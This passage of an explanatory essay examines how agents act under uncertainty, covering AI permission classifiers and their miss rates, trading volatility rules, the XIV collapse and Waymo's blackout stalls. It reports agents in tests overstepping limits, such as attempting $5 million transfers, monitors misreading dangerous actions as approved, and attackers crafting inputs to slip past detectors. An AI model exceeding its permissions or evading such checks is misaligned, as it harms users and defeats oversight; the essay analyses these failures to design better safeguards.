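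Automatic checks must balance preventing harm against interrupting work. In Anthropic's auto mode, a fast filter runs first, then a slower classifier reviews whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Althoubi's check uses fixed rules to look for invalid shell commands before they run.

| Who or what decides | Bad actions allowed | Good actions stopped |
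|---|---|---|
| Althoubi's fixed rules | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Auto mode, fast filter only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 17% | 0.4% |
| The agents tested by Liu and colleagues | 22% | at most 19% |
| Human testers | 86% | no figure |

The rows come from different tests, and only the two for auto mode are directly comparable. The 19 per cent also includes agents that tried to act and failed. Out of 1,000 harmless actions, the fast filter alone would interrupt 85 and the full system 4, but the full system misses more than twice as many dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate on requests with unclear scope, partly because auto mode does not check edits inside the project.

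When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is available.

Models can also learn when to ask users for confirmation. In OpenAI's computer-use tests of this behavior, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes messages. Even an agent that skipped confirmation for only 2% of payments would skip it about 20 times in 1,000 payments.

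Payments therefore need a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have held back, and failed only because the simulated account had too little money. A designer can set such a limit deliberately. For the refunds, a cap of $12 per payment would block a $1,200 refund caused by a misplaced decimal point, but not a second payment of $12 to the same customer. A total cap of $48,000 would stop a script that kept paying people twice, but only after it had spent the $48,000.

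## When the signal stays calm and danger rises

Unlike the refund caps, a scaling rule doesn't protect against danger the agent fails to notice. If danger grows while the uncertainty signal stays low, the agent acts at full size, and in a quiet market it acts at more than its usual size.

### A loss measured in surprises

A volatility-targeting trader holds a position of target / estimated volatility. If the price falls by a fraction x, the share of capital lost is

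loss = target × (x / estimated volatility)

The part in brackets is the shock measured in estimated standard deviations, n. The target and the estimate have to cover the same period as the shock. A target of 10 per cent a year is about 0.63 per cent a day, because volatility grows with the square root of time and a year has about 252 trading days. For a one-day fall, therefore,

loss = 0.63% × n

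The rule is designed so that the trader loses 0.63 per cent in any market on a day when the price falls by one standard deviation. This evens out ordinary swings but not surprises, because a fall of any given size costs the trader most after a calm period, when their position is largest. With estimated volatility at 8 per cent a year, the trader holds 1.25 times their capital and loses 6.25 per cent of it in a 5 per cent fall. With an estimate of 25 per cent, they hold 0.4 times their capital and lose 2 per cent in the same fall.

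*Doomed to repeat it?* (Finger, 2008) measures such surprises in the Dow Jones index of US shares from 1900 to 2008 by dividing each day's return by the volatility that a standard model would have forecast just beforehand. The table lists five of the twenty largest and adds the loss for a trader with a 10 per cent target and no cap.

| Date | Fall in the index | Forecast volatility | Position | Trader's loss |
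|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 1955 | 6.5% | 8.1% | 1.23 | 8.0% |
| 19 October 1987 | 22.6% | 32.4% | 0.31 | 7.0% |
| 13 October 1989 | 6.9% | 11.4% | 0.88 | 6.1% |
| 27 February 2007 | 3.3% | 6.8% | 1.47 | 4.9% |
| 28 October 1929 | 12.8% | 34.2% | 0.29 | 3.7% |

The 1955 fall was less than a third the size of the 1987 crash, but it would have cost this trader more. It followed President Eisenhower's heart attack the previous weekend, which nobody could have predicted from past prices.

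Finger's results also support the rule. In about 30,000 trading days, the index fell by five or more standard deviations on 32 days. A bell curve predicts no such days, but a distribution with fatter tails predicts between 29 and 49. The large surprises were about as common in calm markets as in turbulent ones. A trader with a 10 per cent target could therefore expect to lose at least 3.1 per cent in a day about once every four years, whatever the state of the market. The trader can bear and plan for such a loss, but may face trouble if the next surprise comes from a different distribution.

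### The estimate catches up after the loss

Suppose the price has moved by about 0.5 per cent a day for months, and then falls by 5 per cent. If the trader estimates volatility from the last 22 trading days, the new daily variance is

(21 × 0.5² + 5²) / 22 = 1.375

Estimated volatility rises to 1.17 per cent a day, and the trader cuts the position by 57 per cent. With the exponential weighting of 0.94 described earlier, the new variance is 0.94 × 0.25 + 0.06 × 25 = 1.735, and the cut is 62 per cent. In both cases the trader has already lost 6.3 per cent of their capital. A faster estimate would shrink the next position, but no estimate based on past returns could have reduced the position held during the fall.

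The position also recovers differently under the two methods. The 22-day average gives the fall full weight until it drops out of the window, and then the position returns to its original size overnight. Under exponential weighting, the position is still only 63 per cent of its original size by then. If a second fall comes the next day, the trader using the simple average loses as much as in the first.

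A trader who cuts late can also miss the rebound. After the 1955 fall, Finger's volatility forecast jumped to 30 per cent, which would have reduced the position from 1.23 to 0.33. By the time Eisenhower left hospital in November, the market had recovered its losses. The trader would have held a large position through the whole fall and a much smaller one for at least part of the recovery.

The lag does less harm when trouble builds gradually. In the week before the 1987 crash, the forecast doubled. On 29 September 2008, when the US Congress rejected the first bank rescue plan, the Dow had one of its twenty largest falls ever. Volatility was already so high that Finger counts the fall as a surprise of only 3.7 standard deviations, and the trader would have lost about 2.3 per cent. He also checked whether the VIX, which is calculated from option prices, gave an earlier warning. It rose before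 the falls of 1987, 2001 and 2008, but most of its sharp movements came after a surprise.

### Long calm before banking crises

A calm market seems no more likely than a turbulent one to produce a surprise the next day. Over several years, though, calm may add to the danger, because people respond to it by lending and borrowing more. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested this idea in *Learning from History*, using stock prices from 60 countries, some going back 211 years, and a record of 259 banking crises.

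They calculated each country's annual volatility from 12 monthly returns. A volatility of 15 per cent may be calm for one country and turbulent for another, so they also estimated a slowly changing trend for each country, using only past data, and separated years above the trend from years below it. They then measured how volatility over the previous five years was related to the chance of a crisis beginning, controlling for inflation, public debt, income and political institutions.

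With these other factors controlled for, long periods of below-trend volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. Averaged over five years, a 1 per cent fall in volatility below its trend went with a 1.01 per cent rise in the probability of a crisis. The rise was 0.64 per cent with one year of data and 0.84 per cent with ten. There was only weak evidence that unusually high volatility predicts crises. In smaller datasets that began in the 1960s and 1980s, lending and banks' leverage grew after long calm periods, which supports the proposed explanation.

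*Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (2018), by the same economists, reports an AUROC of 0.76 for low volatility as a predictor of banking crises. A warning this accurate may be useful to a regulator who can ask banks to hold more capital. It is much less useful to a trader, who could leave the market years too early, and it does not cover sudden falls in share prices.

Volatility scaling is also one way that calm leads to risk. Danielsson and colleagues explain that many financial institutions use volatility to manage their risk, so when volatility falls, they can take larger positions under the same risk limit.

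### The volatility paradox

*A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2014) shows how this can happen even if everyone anticipates the danger. In the model, "experts" use capital more productively than households do, and borrow to buy more of it. Exogenous risk comes from outside shocks, such as bad news about productivity. Experts who lose money have to sell capital to households at lower prices, which reduces the wealth of all the other experts and forces more sales. The extra price swings from these sales are endogenous risk.

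When exogenous risk is low, experts hold less of their own money relative to their assets. Suppose an expert has 100 of their own money and assets of 500, a ratio of five. If the assets lose 4 per cent, the expert is left with 80 of their own money and assets of 480, and has to sell 80 of assets to return to that ratio. If the outside world becomes half as volatile and the expert doubles the ratio to ten, the same 100 supports assets of 1,000. A 4 per cent loss then leaves 60 of their own money and assets of 960, and the expert has to sell 360, four and a half times as much.

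The table gives some results for different levels of exogenous risk. The middle row gives the average time, in the model's units, from normal conditions to the point where experts start selling to households.

| | Exogenous risk 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest endogenous risk | 6.64% | 6.69% | 6.51% | 6.33% |
| Average time until sales begin | 24.2 | 31.8 | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Share of time with capital in households' hands | 14.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% | 3.1% |

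In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, making the outside world a hundred times calmer hardly changes the worst endogenous risk, a result they call the volatility paradox. It does reduce the share of time spent in crisis, but only up to a point. The worst swings depend mainly on how little the capital is worth to the households who end up buying it. An agent that wants to know how far prices could fall would therefore learn more from how much other investors have borrowed, and from who could buy if they had to sell, than from recent volatility.

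The paradox arises only when the agents together are large enough to move the price. It doesn't apply to a robot that drives faster on a floor it believes is dry, because its speed doesn't make the floor wetter.

### The collapse of XIV

XIV was a note issued by Credit Suisse for investors who wanted to bet on the stock market staying calm. Its value moved each day in the opposite direction to an index of VIX futures, which are contracts on the future level of the VIX. If the index fell by 2 per cent in a day, XIV rose by 2 per cent. According to InvestmentNews' *Exchange-traded notes add another layer of risk* (2018), XIV gained 81.2 per cent in 2016 and 188 per cent in 2017, which turned $100 into $522. BloombergQuint's *The Day The Vix Doubled* describes these years as part of a long period in which stock market turbulence was about half its historical average.

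On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 index of US shares fell by about 4 per cent, and Credit Suisse's XIV notes lost almost all their value. The most detailed account is in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. It takes its facts from the investors' complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. XIV's calculated value fell from $108.37 to $72.59 by 4 p.m., when the stock market closed, and to just over $4 by 4:15, a total fall of 96 per cent. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, puts the fall at 84 per cent. Credit Suisse ended the notes later that month and paid investors $5.99 for each one.

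The note's own design contributed to the collapse. Its issuer hedged by selling futures, and had to keep the value of those futures equal to the value of the notes. Suppose both are worth $100 and futures rise by a third. The issuer's futures are now worth $133 and the notes only $67, so the issuer has to buy back $66 of futures. Its purchases raise the price, so it has to buy still more. Funds that bet on rising volatility had to buy at the same time, and BIS found signs that other traders had started buying earlier in anticipation. Traders exchanged 115,862 contracts in one minute, about a quarter of the whole market.

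According to the complaint, a 4 per cent fall in shares would normally have raised VIX futures prices by 15 to 25 per cent, but that day they rose by nearly 100 per cent. CFA Institute's *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products*, which summarises a 2021 study, likewise attributes the losses to forced purchases in a market where a few products held a large share.

An agent could not have learned about a 96 per cent loss from XIV's past returns, because XIV had never had one, but there were other warnings. According to the complaint, issuers' purchases had pushed futures up too far and XIV down on three earlier occasions. In the week before the collapse, Credit Suisse increased the number of notes by at least 38.9 per cent. It had warned investors in its own documents that "[t]he long term expected value of your ETNs is zero" (an ETN is an exchange-traded note). An estimate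 of how many futures issuers would have to buy after a sharp rise, compared with normal trading volume, would have been a better guide to the danger than XIV's volatility.

The official estimate of XIV's value was then wrong too. For an hour after 4:09 p.m., it was between about $24 and $27, when the notes were worth about $4. Investors bought more than $700 million of the notes during that hour. The estimate did not change for the last half hour, so an agent calculating volatility from it would have got zero.

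### Floors, caps and stress limits

A floor is a minimum value for the volatility estimate. With a 10 per cent target and a floor of 16 per cent, the trader never holds more than 0.625 times their capital, so they lose 3.1 per cent of that capital in a 5 per cent fall after a calm period, instead of 6.25 per cent. A cap of 0.625 on the position has the same effect. But if a later step enlarges the position, for example by multiplying it by the agent's confidence in a forecast, only a cap that the system applies last will still limit it.

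A cap can also be too high to help much. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Futures Intraday Volatility Target Indices Methodology* describes indices with a volatility target of 40 per cent and a maximum exposure of four times capital. At a volatility of 8 per cent, the formula alone would set exposure at five times capital. With the cap, a sudden 5 per cent fall would cost 20 per cent of capital instead of 25 per cent, and a sudden 25 per cent fall would still cost all of it.

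A stress limit works backwards from the loss:

largest position = largest acceptable loss / assumed shock

A trader who can accept losing 10 per cent in a day, and assumes that shares could fall by 20 per cent, never holds more than half their capital in shares, however calm the market is. At a volatility of 8 per cent, the trader holds shares worth 0.5 times their capital instead of 1.25 times. If shares earn 5 per cent a year above cash, the limit costs 3.75 percentage points of expected return in each year at that volatility.

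The limit also works only if the assumed shock is large enough. A trader who relied on the usual reaction of VIX futures might have assumed that XIV could lose 25 per cent in a day. The formula would then have allowed 40 per cent of capital in XIV, and the trader would have lost 38 per cent of all capital when XIV fell 96 per cent. The note's terms were a better source for the shock than its history, because something that moves opposite to an index loses everything if the index doubles in a day. The right shock was therefore 100 per cent, which made the largest position a tenth of capital.

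### A hazard that the sensors miss

Other agents can have the same problem. Suppose the delivery robot's only distance sensor is a laser that scans horizontally, 20 centimetres above the floor. When somebody leaves the door to a descending staircase open, the laser passes over the steps and the robot registers free space. All five of its models receive this reading and predict a clear path, so the robot drives on at full speed. A larger ensemble would not help, because every added model would receive the same reading. The robot needs a separate downward-pointing sensor that cuts the motors when it detects no floor, whatever the models predict. This requires extra hardware and causes some needless stops, for example on a black mat that reflects too little light.

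Sometimes the sensor records the hazard but the network discards the information that would reveal it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether it could detect dogs as unfamiliar. They measured the Mahalanobis distance between the network's internal features for dogs and those for its training images. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

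They then tested larger networks trained on a much wider range of photographs. They trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Designers could not train a real detector this way, because they don't know what it will meet. Even this classifier could not fully separate the hardest images, so the features did not contain enough information. Choosing the most useful features for one unfamiliar set improved detection of that set but worsened detection of others, so designers can't rely on tuning a detector against the hazards they know about. These tests covered new kinds of object, and a detector may do better with blur or noise.

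### Familiar inputs with new consequences

Suppose a software agent empties a temporary folder every night, and an administrator replaces the folder with a link to a shared company drive. The agent sees the same folder name, issues the same command and gets the same success message as on the previous 500 nights. A signal that measures how unfamiliar these inputs are will therefore stay low while the agent deletes everyone's files.

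The agent can catch the change only by checking the outcome. For example, it could delete 100 files, check that free space has risen on the disk it meant to clear, and stop if it hasn't. Checking slows the job and doesn't save the first 100 files. Keeping deleted files for a week would make the mistake reversible, but the company would have to pay for the storage.

Outcome checks have to measure the right thing. If the agent only checks whether the command succeeded, the result is the same as before.

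### Drift that resets the baseline

Suppose the robot's brakes wear out slowly, so its stopping distance grows by 0.5 per cent a week. The robot compares each week's distance with the average of the previous four weeks and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 5 per cent. The difference is always about 1.3 per cent, so the alarm never sounds. After two years, the robot needs 32 centimetres to stop from its usual speed instead of 19.

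If the robot compared each week's measurements with those from its first day, it would raise the alarm after ten weeks. Its designers would have to keep the first-day measurements and repeat them under the same conditions. The robot would also raise alarms about harmless permanent changes, such as a new floor covering, and each time somebody would have to decide whether to replace the reference measurements. Replacing them too readily would bring back the original problem.

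Investors' baselines can drift in the same way. The effect of low volatility is weaker over ten years than over five, and Danielsson and colleagues suggest this is because unusual calm eventually comes to seem normal. Financial regulators have a way to keep old crises in the calculation of the deposits that clearing houses demand from traders. *Review of RTS No 153/2013 with respect to procyclicality of CCP margin* (2023), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, covers tools that include an extra buffer and a weight of 25 per cent on observations from stressed markets.

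A trader could apply the same weight to a volatility estimate. If current volatility is 8 per cent and stressed volatility is 40, the blended estimate is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 40 = 16 per cent. With a 10 per cent volatility target, the position is 0.625 instead of 1.25. In a crisis, when current volatility is also 40 per cent, blending leaves the estimate at 40. The smaller position halves both the expected gain in calm markets and the loss from a sudden fall, but the estimate would be accurate only if the stressed data resembled the next crisis.

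### Models that share a blind spot

A company might have three language models from different developers check each risky command, and go ahead if they agree. The check is much weaker if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose their errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of r. The typical disagreement between them is then √(1 − r) times the typical error, so it equals the typical error when the errors are independent, but is less than half as large when r = 0.77 and less than a quarter as large when r = 0.95. A bias that all three models share adds nothing to the disagreement.

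The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. All three also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro's conclusion that they behave like one forecaster with some noise added is too strong, because part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will make identical errors on every toss without sharing any misconception. The models are also several generations old.

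*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem with the coin by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer. This happened often, and more so among more accurate models, which suggests that better models will not necessarily be better at checking each other. But the format of a test can also create agreement. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared 24 models on multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters, and this pattern depended on a single small model.

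The evidence is enough to conclude that agreement among models doesn't prove a command is safe, but not to estimate how often today's models would approve the same bad command. Adding a fourth model costs more and may provide very little new information. A different kind of check, such as a fixed rule or a trial run on a copy of the data, is less likely to fail for the same reason as the models. However, fixed rules also block some good commands, as they did in Althoubi's tests.

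### Inputs chosen to look normal

An attacker can search for inputs that a detector misses. Suppose an agent automatically pays invoices that resemble the supplier's earlier ones, and its detector catches 99.9 per cent of forged invoices in tests. An attacker with a copy of the detector can try 5,000 forgeries in private. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent, and the attacker sends only that one. The agent's signal is low for this invoice because the attacker selected it to be low, so the detection rate from the tests is almost irrelevant.

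The company can protect itself with checks that don't depend on how the invoice looks. Before paying into a new bank account, an employee can call the supplier on a number already on file, though this delays payment to honest suppliers who have changed banks. A cap on weekly payments to each supplier limits the damage but also delays large genuine orders. An attacker who learns the cap is $5,000 can stay just below it and take nearly $260,000 in a year, unless somebody compares the payments with the goods that arrived.

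## When acting smaller does harm

An agent can also do harm when its signal works and it acts smaller as its designers intended. In the earlier examples of the half-converted database and the helicopter that loses thrust, the agent's own action causes the harm. The reduction can also do harm through its effect on others, such as traders who own the same shares or drivers behind the same car.

### Many funds selling at once

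One small trader who sells after a fall hardly moves the price. When many funds follow the same volatility rule, their sales push the price down, the new fall raises their volatility estimates, and the rule tells them to sell more. Suppose a fall of 1 per cent makes the funds sell $10 billion of shares, and selling $10 billion lowers the price by a further 0.2 per cent. That second fall triggers more sales, which cause a third fall of 0.04 per cent, and so on. If each fall causes another one k times as large, an initial fall of x grows to

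x / (1 − k)

Suppose funds follow a rule to sell when prices fall, and each fall of 1 per cent triggers sales that lower prices by a further k per cent. If k is 0.2, an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to 1.25 per cent. If four times as much money follows the rule, k rises to 0.8 and the total fall is 5 per cent. If k is 1 or more, prices keep falling until other investors buy or the funds have nothing left to sell.

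Funds of this kind sold heavily twice in 2026, first in March, when the conflict between the US and Iran drove up oil prices. The bank Nomura estimated that volatility-linked funds and trend followers (funds that buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling) sold about $108 billion net between the start of March and early April, according to Newsmax's *Volatility Funds Flip the Script on March Selloff* (2026).

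Markets then calmed and the funds bought again. By 1 October, volatility-control funds held more shares relative to their assets than at almost any time since 2010. *Volatility-Control Funds Neared Record Equity Exposure, Raising Selloff Risk* (2026) reports a Barclays estimate that a typical fund with a 10 per cent volatility target had about 88 per cent of its money in shares. If markets became even calmer, such funds might buy another $25 billion of shares. In a mildly bad scenario, they would cut their allocation to below 40 per cent and sell more than $100 billion. Volatility targeting sets the allocation by dividing the target by estimated volatility, so an allocation of 88 per cent implies estimated volatility of about 11 per cent, and 40 per cent implies 25.

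The bad scenario soon arrived, as the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell by 19.8 per cent and the S&P 500 by up to 12 per cent between 6 October and 20 November. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that volatility-control funds sold about $400 billion of shares from mid-October. This figure is hard to reconcile with estimates that the funds manage $300 billion to $500 billion. Even if their volatility estimates had reached 40 per cent, the rule would have cut the typical allocation from 88 to 25 per cent, and the funds would have sold $190 billion to $315 billion of shares. The $400 billion may include shares that the funds sold more than once, or sales by a wider group of funds.

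Estimates for trend followers also conflict. Goldman Sachs put their sales at $57 billion over a month, according to NDTV Profit's *Dip Buyers Hesitate To Step In*. A few days later, it expected them to sell $68 billion in the next five trading days, about as much as in the five days to 20 November (etnet's *股市反覆太快，高盛料商品交易顧問未來數天或拋售680億美元股票* (2026)). Goldman's models had also forecast sales of $80.6 billion if shares kept falling, $65.8 billion if they stayed flat and $28.6 billion if they rose (Ta Nea's *Goldman Sachs* (2026)). Only the $52 billion difference between the falling and rising cases could feed a loop of selling and falling prices. The other $28.6 billion would be sold even in a recovery, because trend signals take time to turn.

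### How much the selling mattered

These sums are small compared with the whole market. Sales of $108 billion were about 0.2 per cent of the S&P 500's value in April, which was roughly $55 trillion. $400 billion would be only 0.6 per cent of the $66 trillion that World Journal's *美股藏了顆雷* gives for the autumn.

Investors also had other reasons to sell. Randewich, Valetkevitch and Carew (2026), in *AI tech rout prompts US investors to rush into value stocks*, cite expected interest rate rises, high valuations and a 46 per cent slump in the chip maker Nvidia. Hedge funds in general had already sold so much that they had little left to sell when technology shares plunged again on 5 November, and Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* calls them "innocent" of the fall.

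But market value is a poor measure, because most shareholders don't trade in any given week. Dogra reports in *Global equity funds log biggest weekly outflow in 14 months* that investors withdrew $22.7 billion from share funds worldwide in the week to 25 November. If Goldman's later estimate is right, trend followers alone had sold about three times as much the week before. The selling also spread beyond shares. Urbahn (2026) says in *Ad-hoc*, a note from the bank Berenberg, that rising volatility forced rule-based investors to cut positions of many kinds, and that gold and copper also fell by nearly 10 per cent. Urbahn adds that options dealers had to sell as prices fell, which pushed prices down further.

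The funds therefore probably deepened the November fall, but did not start it. The figures show that they sold while prices were falling, as their rules require, but not how much less prices would have fallen without them. XIV's collapse is clearer evidence of a loop, because the forced purchases were very large relative to the VIX futures market.

### Robotaxis that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, a check that Waymo had introduced "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was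 smaller. They waited where they were until an assistant replied.

One car's question causes little delay when no other cars have questions. Suppose five assistants each need 30 seconds per question, so together they can answer ten a minute. At eight questions a minute, the waits are short. At twelve, the backlog grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a car with a new question waits 12 minutes for an assistant. The waiting cars also block traffic, which can leave other cars stuck and lead to more questions.

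Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a timeline that fits this pattern. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Questions began to far exceed their normal volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, which suggests that many were unnecessary. But some cars may have continued only because an assistant had confirmed that it was safe, and Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

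*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars that had stopped taking new passengers still had to get off the road.

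SFMTA says it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, but it also says that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many remote assistants it has per car or how long its cars had blocked traffic (SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*). Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how large a surge the system could handle.

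In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that pausing in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not may not qualify as a minimal risk condition. If a car depends on a person to get it out, it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation. Smith also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant may have to free particular cars first, and a system that handles each car separately may not find the right order.

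### Braking in front of other drivers

A stop can also increase the risk of a collision. According to Fortune (2025), videos from the power cut showed some Waymo cars stopping in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. SFMTA describes delays rather than collisions, but a sudden stop at higher speed leaves other drivers less room to avoid a crash.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind it. A plastic bag blows across the road. The self-driving car can't identify it, so it brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops within 25 metres. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. That driver needs 63 metres to stop but has only 45, and hits the self-driving car at about 15 metres per second. If the self-driving car had braked at 2 metres per second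 squared instead, the gap would never have fallen below 16 metres.

Gentle braking can also cause a collision. At 2 metres per second squared, the first car needs 100 metres to stop, so it would hit a real obstacle 50 metres ahead. The right amount of braking depends on how likely the object is to be solid and how close the following car is. A rule that sets speed only by uncertainty about what lies ahead doesn't account for the following car.

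### Caution that is hard to leave

An agent that acts less may never collect the data it needs to regain confidence, as with the robot that never drove faster on wet floors. Suppose a trading agent stops after a run of bad forecasts and will start again only when its recent trades have been profitable. It makes no trades, so it never restarts. It can avoid this by continuing to make forecasts and checking them against prices without risking money. A robot can't test its brakes this way, because it has to brake to learn how well they grip.

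The conveyor-belt controller described earlier avoids this trap because every step without a loss raises its speed setting, even when the belt is standing still. But it also speeds up if the danger is still there, and detects the danger only from the next loss.

A cautious agent can also miss a recovery. On 8 April 2026, the shareholdings of volatility-linked funds and trend followers were low, at the 20th percentile of their past levels. *“Spot Up, 'VIX' Up” as Investors Hedge Record Highs in US Equities* (Tom, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 was at record highs by 27 April. Nomura had expected that, if volatility eased, the funds would buy back only about $20 billion by early May, less than a fifth of what they had sold, so they probably missed much of the rise.

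The same thing seems to have happened in the autumn. By 1 December, the S&P 500 had regained nearly 7 per cent from its November low. The next day, EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees $47.4 Billion in U.S. Stock Buying If Volatility Eases* (2026) reported Nomura's estimate that volatility-control funds could buy up to $47.4 billion of US shares over the following month, which suggests that they had not yet fully rebuilt their positions. A fund that kept 88 per cent of its money in shares while the market fell by 12 per cent and then rose by 7 would have lost 5.1 per cent overall. A fund that cut its allocation from 88 to 40 per cent halfway through the fall, and kept it there, would have lost the same amount, because the cut saved about 3 percentage points in the fall and gave up about as much in the recovery. The second fund's loss at the market's low would still have been smaller, and the cut would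 have helped more if prices had kept falling.

An attacker can use an agent's caution to stop it from working. If the agent that pays invoices refers unusual ones to an employee who can check 30 an hour, an attacker can create 20 hours of work by sending 600 strange invoices, none of which has to fool the detector. Honest suppliers then wait for their money, or the employee starts approving invoices without reading them and lets a forged one through. The power cut had a similar effect on Waymo's assistants without any attacker.

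The company could limit how many referrals one sender can cause and keep a separate queue for known suppliers, although new suppliers would then wait longer. Making the detector less sensitive would also shorten the queue, but more forged invoices would pass.

When funds cut their positions predictably, other traders can profit by selling before them and buying back afterwards. BIS found signs that traders did the reverse during the collapse of XIV, buying futures before the issuers did.

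### Cutting gradually and by different rules

Funds can weaken the loop among them by spreading each cut over several days. Suppose funds with $400 billion in total must cut their allocation to shares from 88 to 40 per cent. If they do so in one day, they sell $192 billion. If each fund closes a fifth of the remaining gap every day, they sell $38 billion on the first day and still hold 78 per cent in shares. This gives other buyers time to arrive. But if the market falls by 5 per cent the next day, each fund loses 3.9 per cent instead of 2.

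Waymo also told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. It says this kept them from adding to congestion, but reports peaked after 6 p.m., which suggests that the staggered withdrawal worked only partly or began too late.

Funds could also follow different rules, for example by estimating volatility over different periods. If the funds holding half the money in the earlier example react months later, k drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to 1.7 per cent instead of 5. The slower funds still have to sell if volatility stays high, and until then they carry more risk.

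Evidence from hedge funds suggests that different strategies are not enough to prevent simultaneous selling. Multi-strategy funds employ many separate teams so that their trades will be unrelated. But Hindustan Times reports that many of these funds make a team start selling once it has lost 5 per cent, and may close it after 7.5 per cent. In October 2026, losses forced many teams to sell. Teams with different forecasts can still sell together if they own similar shares and have the same loss limit. To prevent this, a fund would have to vary the limits as well and accept larger losses from some teams.

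### Choosing a fallback and limiting the wait

A car needs different fallbacks in different places. At a dark signal with light traffic, it can proceed as at a four-way stop. If it becomes uncertain in the middle of an intersection, it should usually clear the intersection before stopping. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests for help. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could often cross dark signals without help, but Waymo's filing gives no test results for the new system.

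A fallback also has to work when nobody can answer. The power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans suited to their fleet size and test them in exercises with the city. In May 2026, Waymo submitted its procedures for rider safety during disruptions at the request of the California Public Utilities Commission's staff (CPUC, 2026). Disruptions can also endanger people who aren't Waymo's passengers, such as those in the delayed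 ambulance.

Designers can also limit how long an agent may wait before it does something else. Suppose an assistant's answer reduces a car's chance of a crash from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. If a crash costs $100,000, the answer is worth $8. The table shows how long it is worth waiting for the answer, depending on how much the car's delay costs other people. These costs, in the second column, are invented.

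| Where the car waits | Cost to others per minute | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|
| Parked at the kerb | $0.05 | 160 minutes |
| In a traffic lane | $2 | 4 minutes |
| In an intersection on an ambulance route | $20 | 24 seconds |

A fleet also needs a limit, such as a maximum number of cars waiting for answers at once. When the fleet reaches it, the company stops sending cars into the area. Waymo has introduced an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. On the day of the power cut, almost an hour passed between the surge in questions and the decision to suspend service, so an earlier alert could have kept some cars off the streets.

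The agent is still uncertain when the time limit passes, so it shouldn't carry out its original plan. Otherwise, an attacker could cause a bad action by keeping the assistants busy until then. A car can instead drive slowly to the nearest kerb, and a payment agent can hold the one suspicious invoice while it pays the others.
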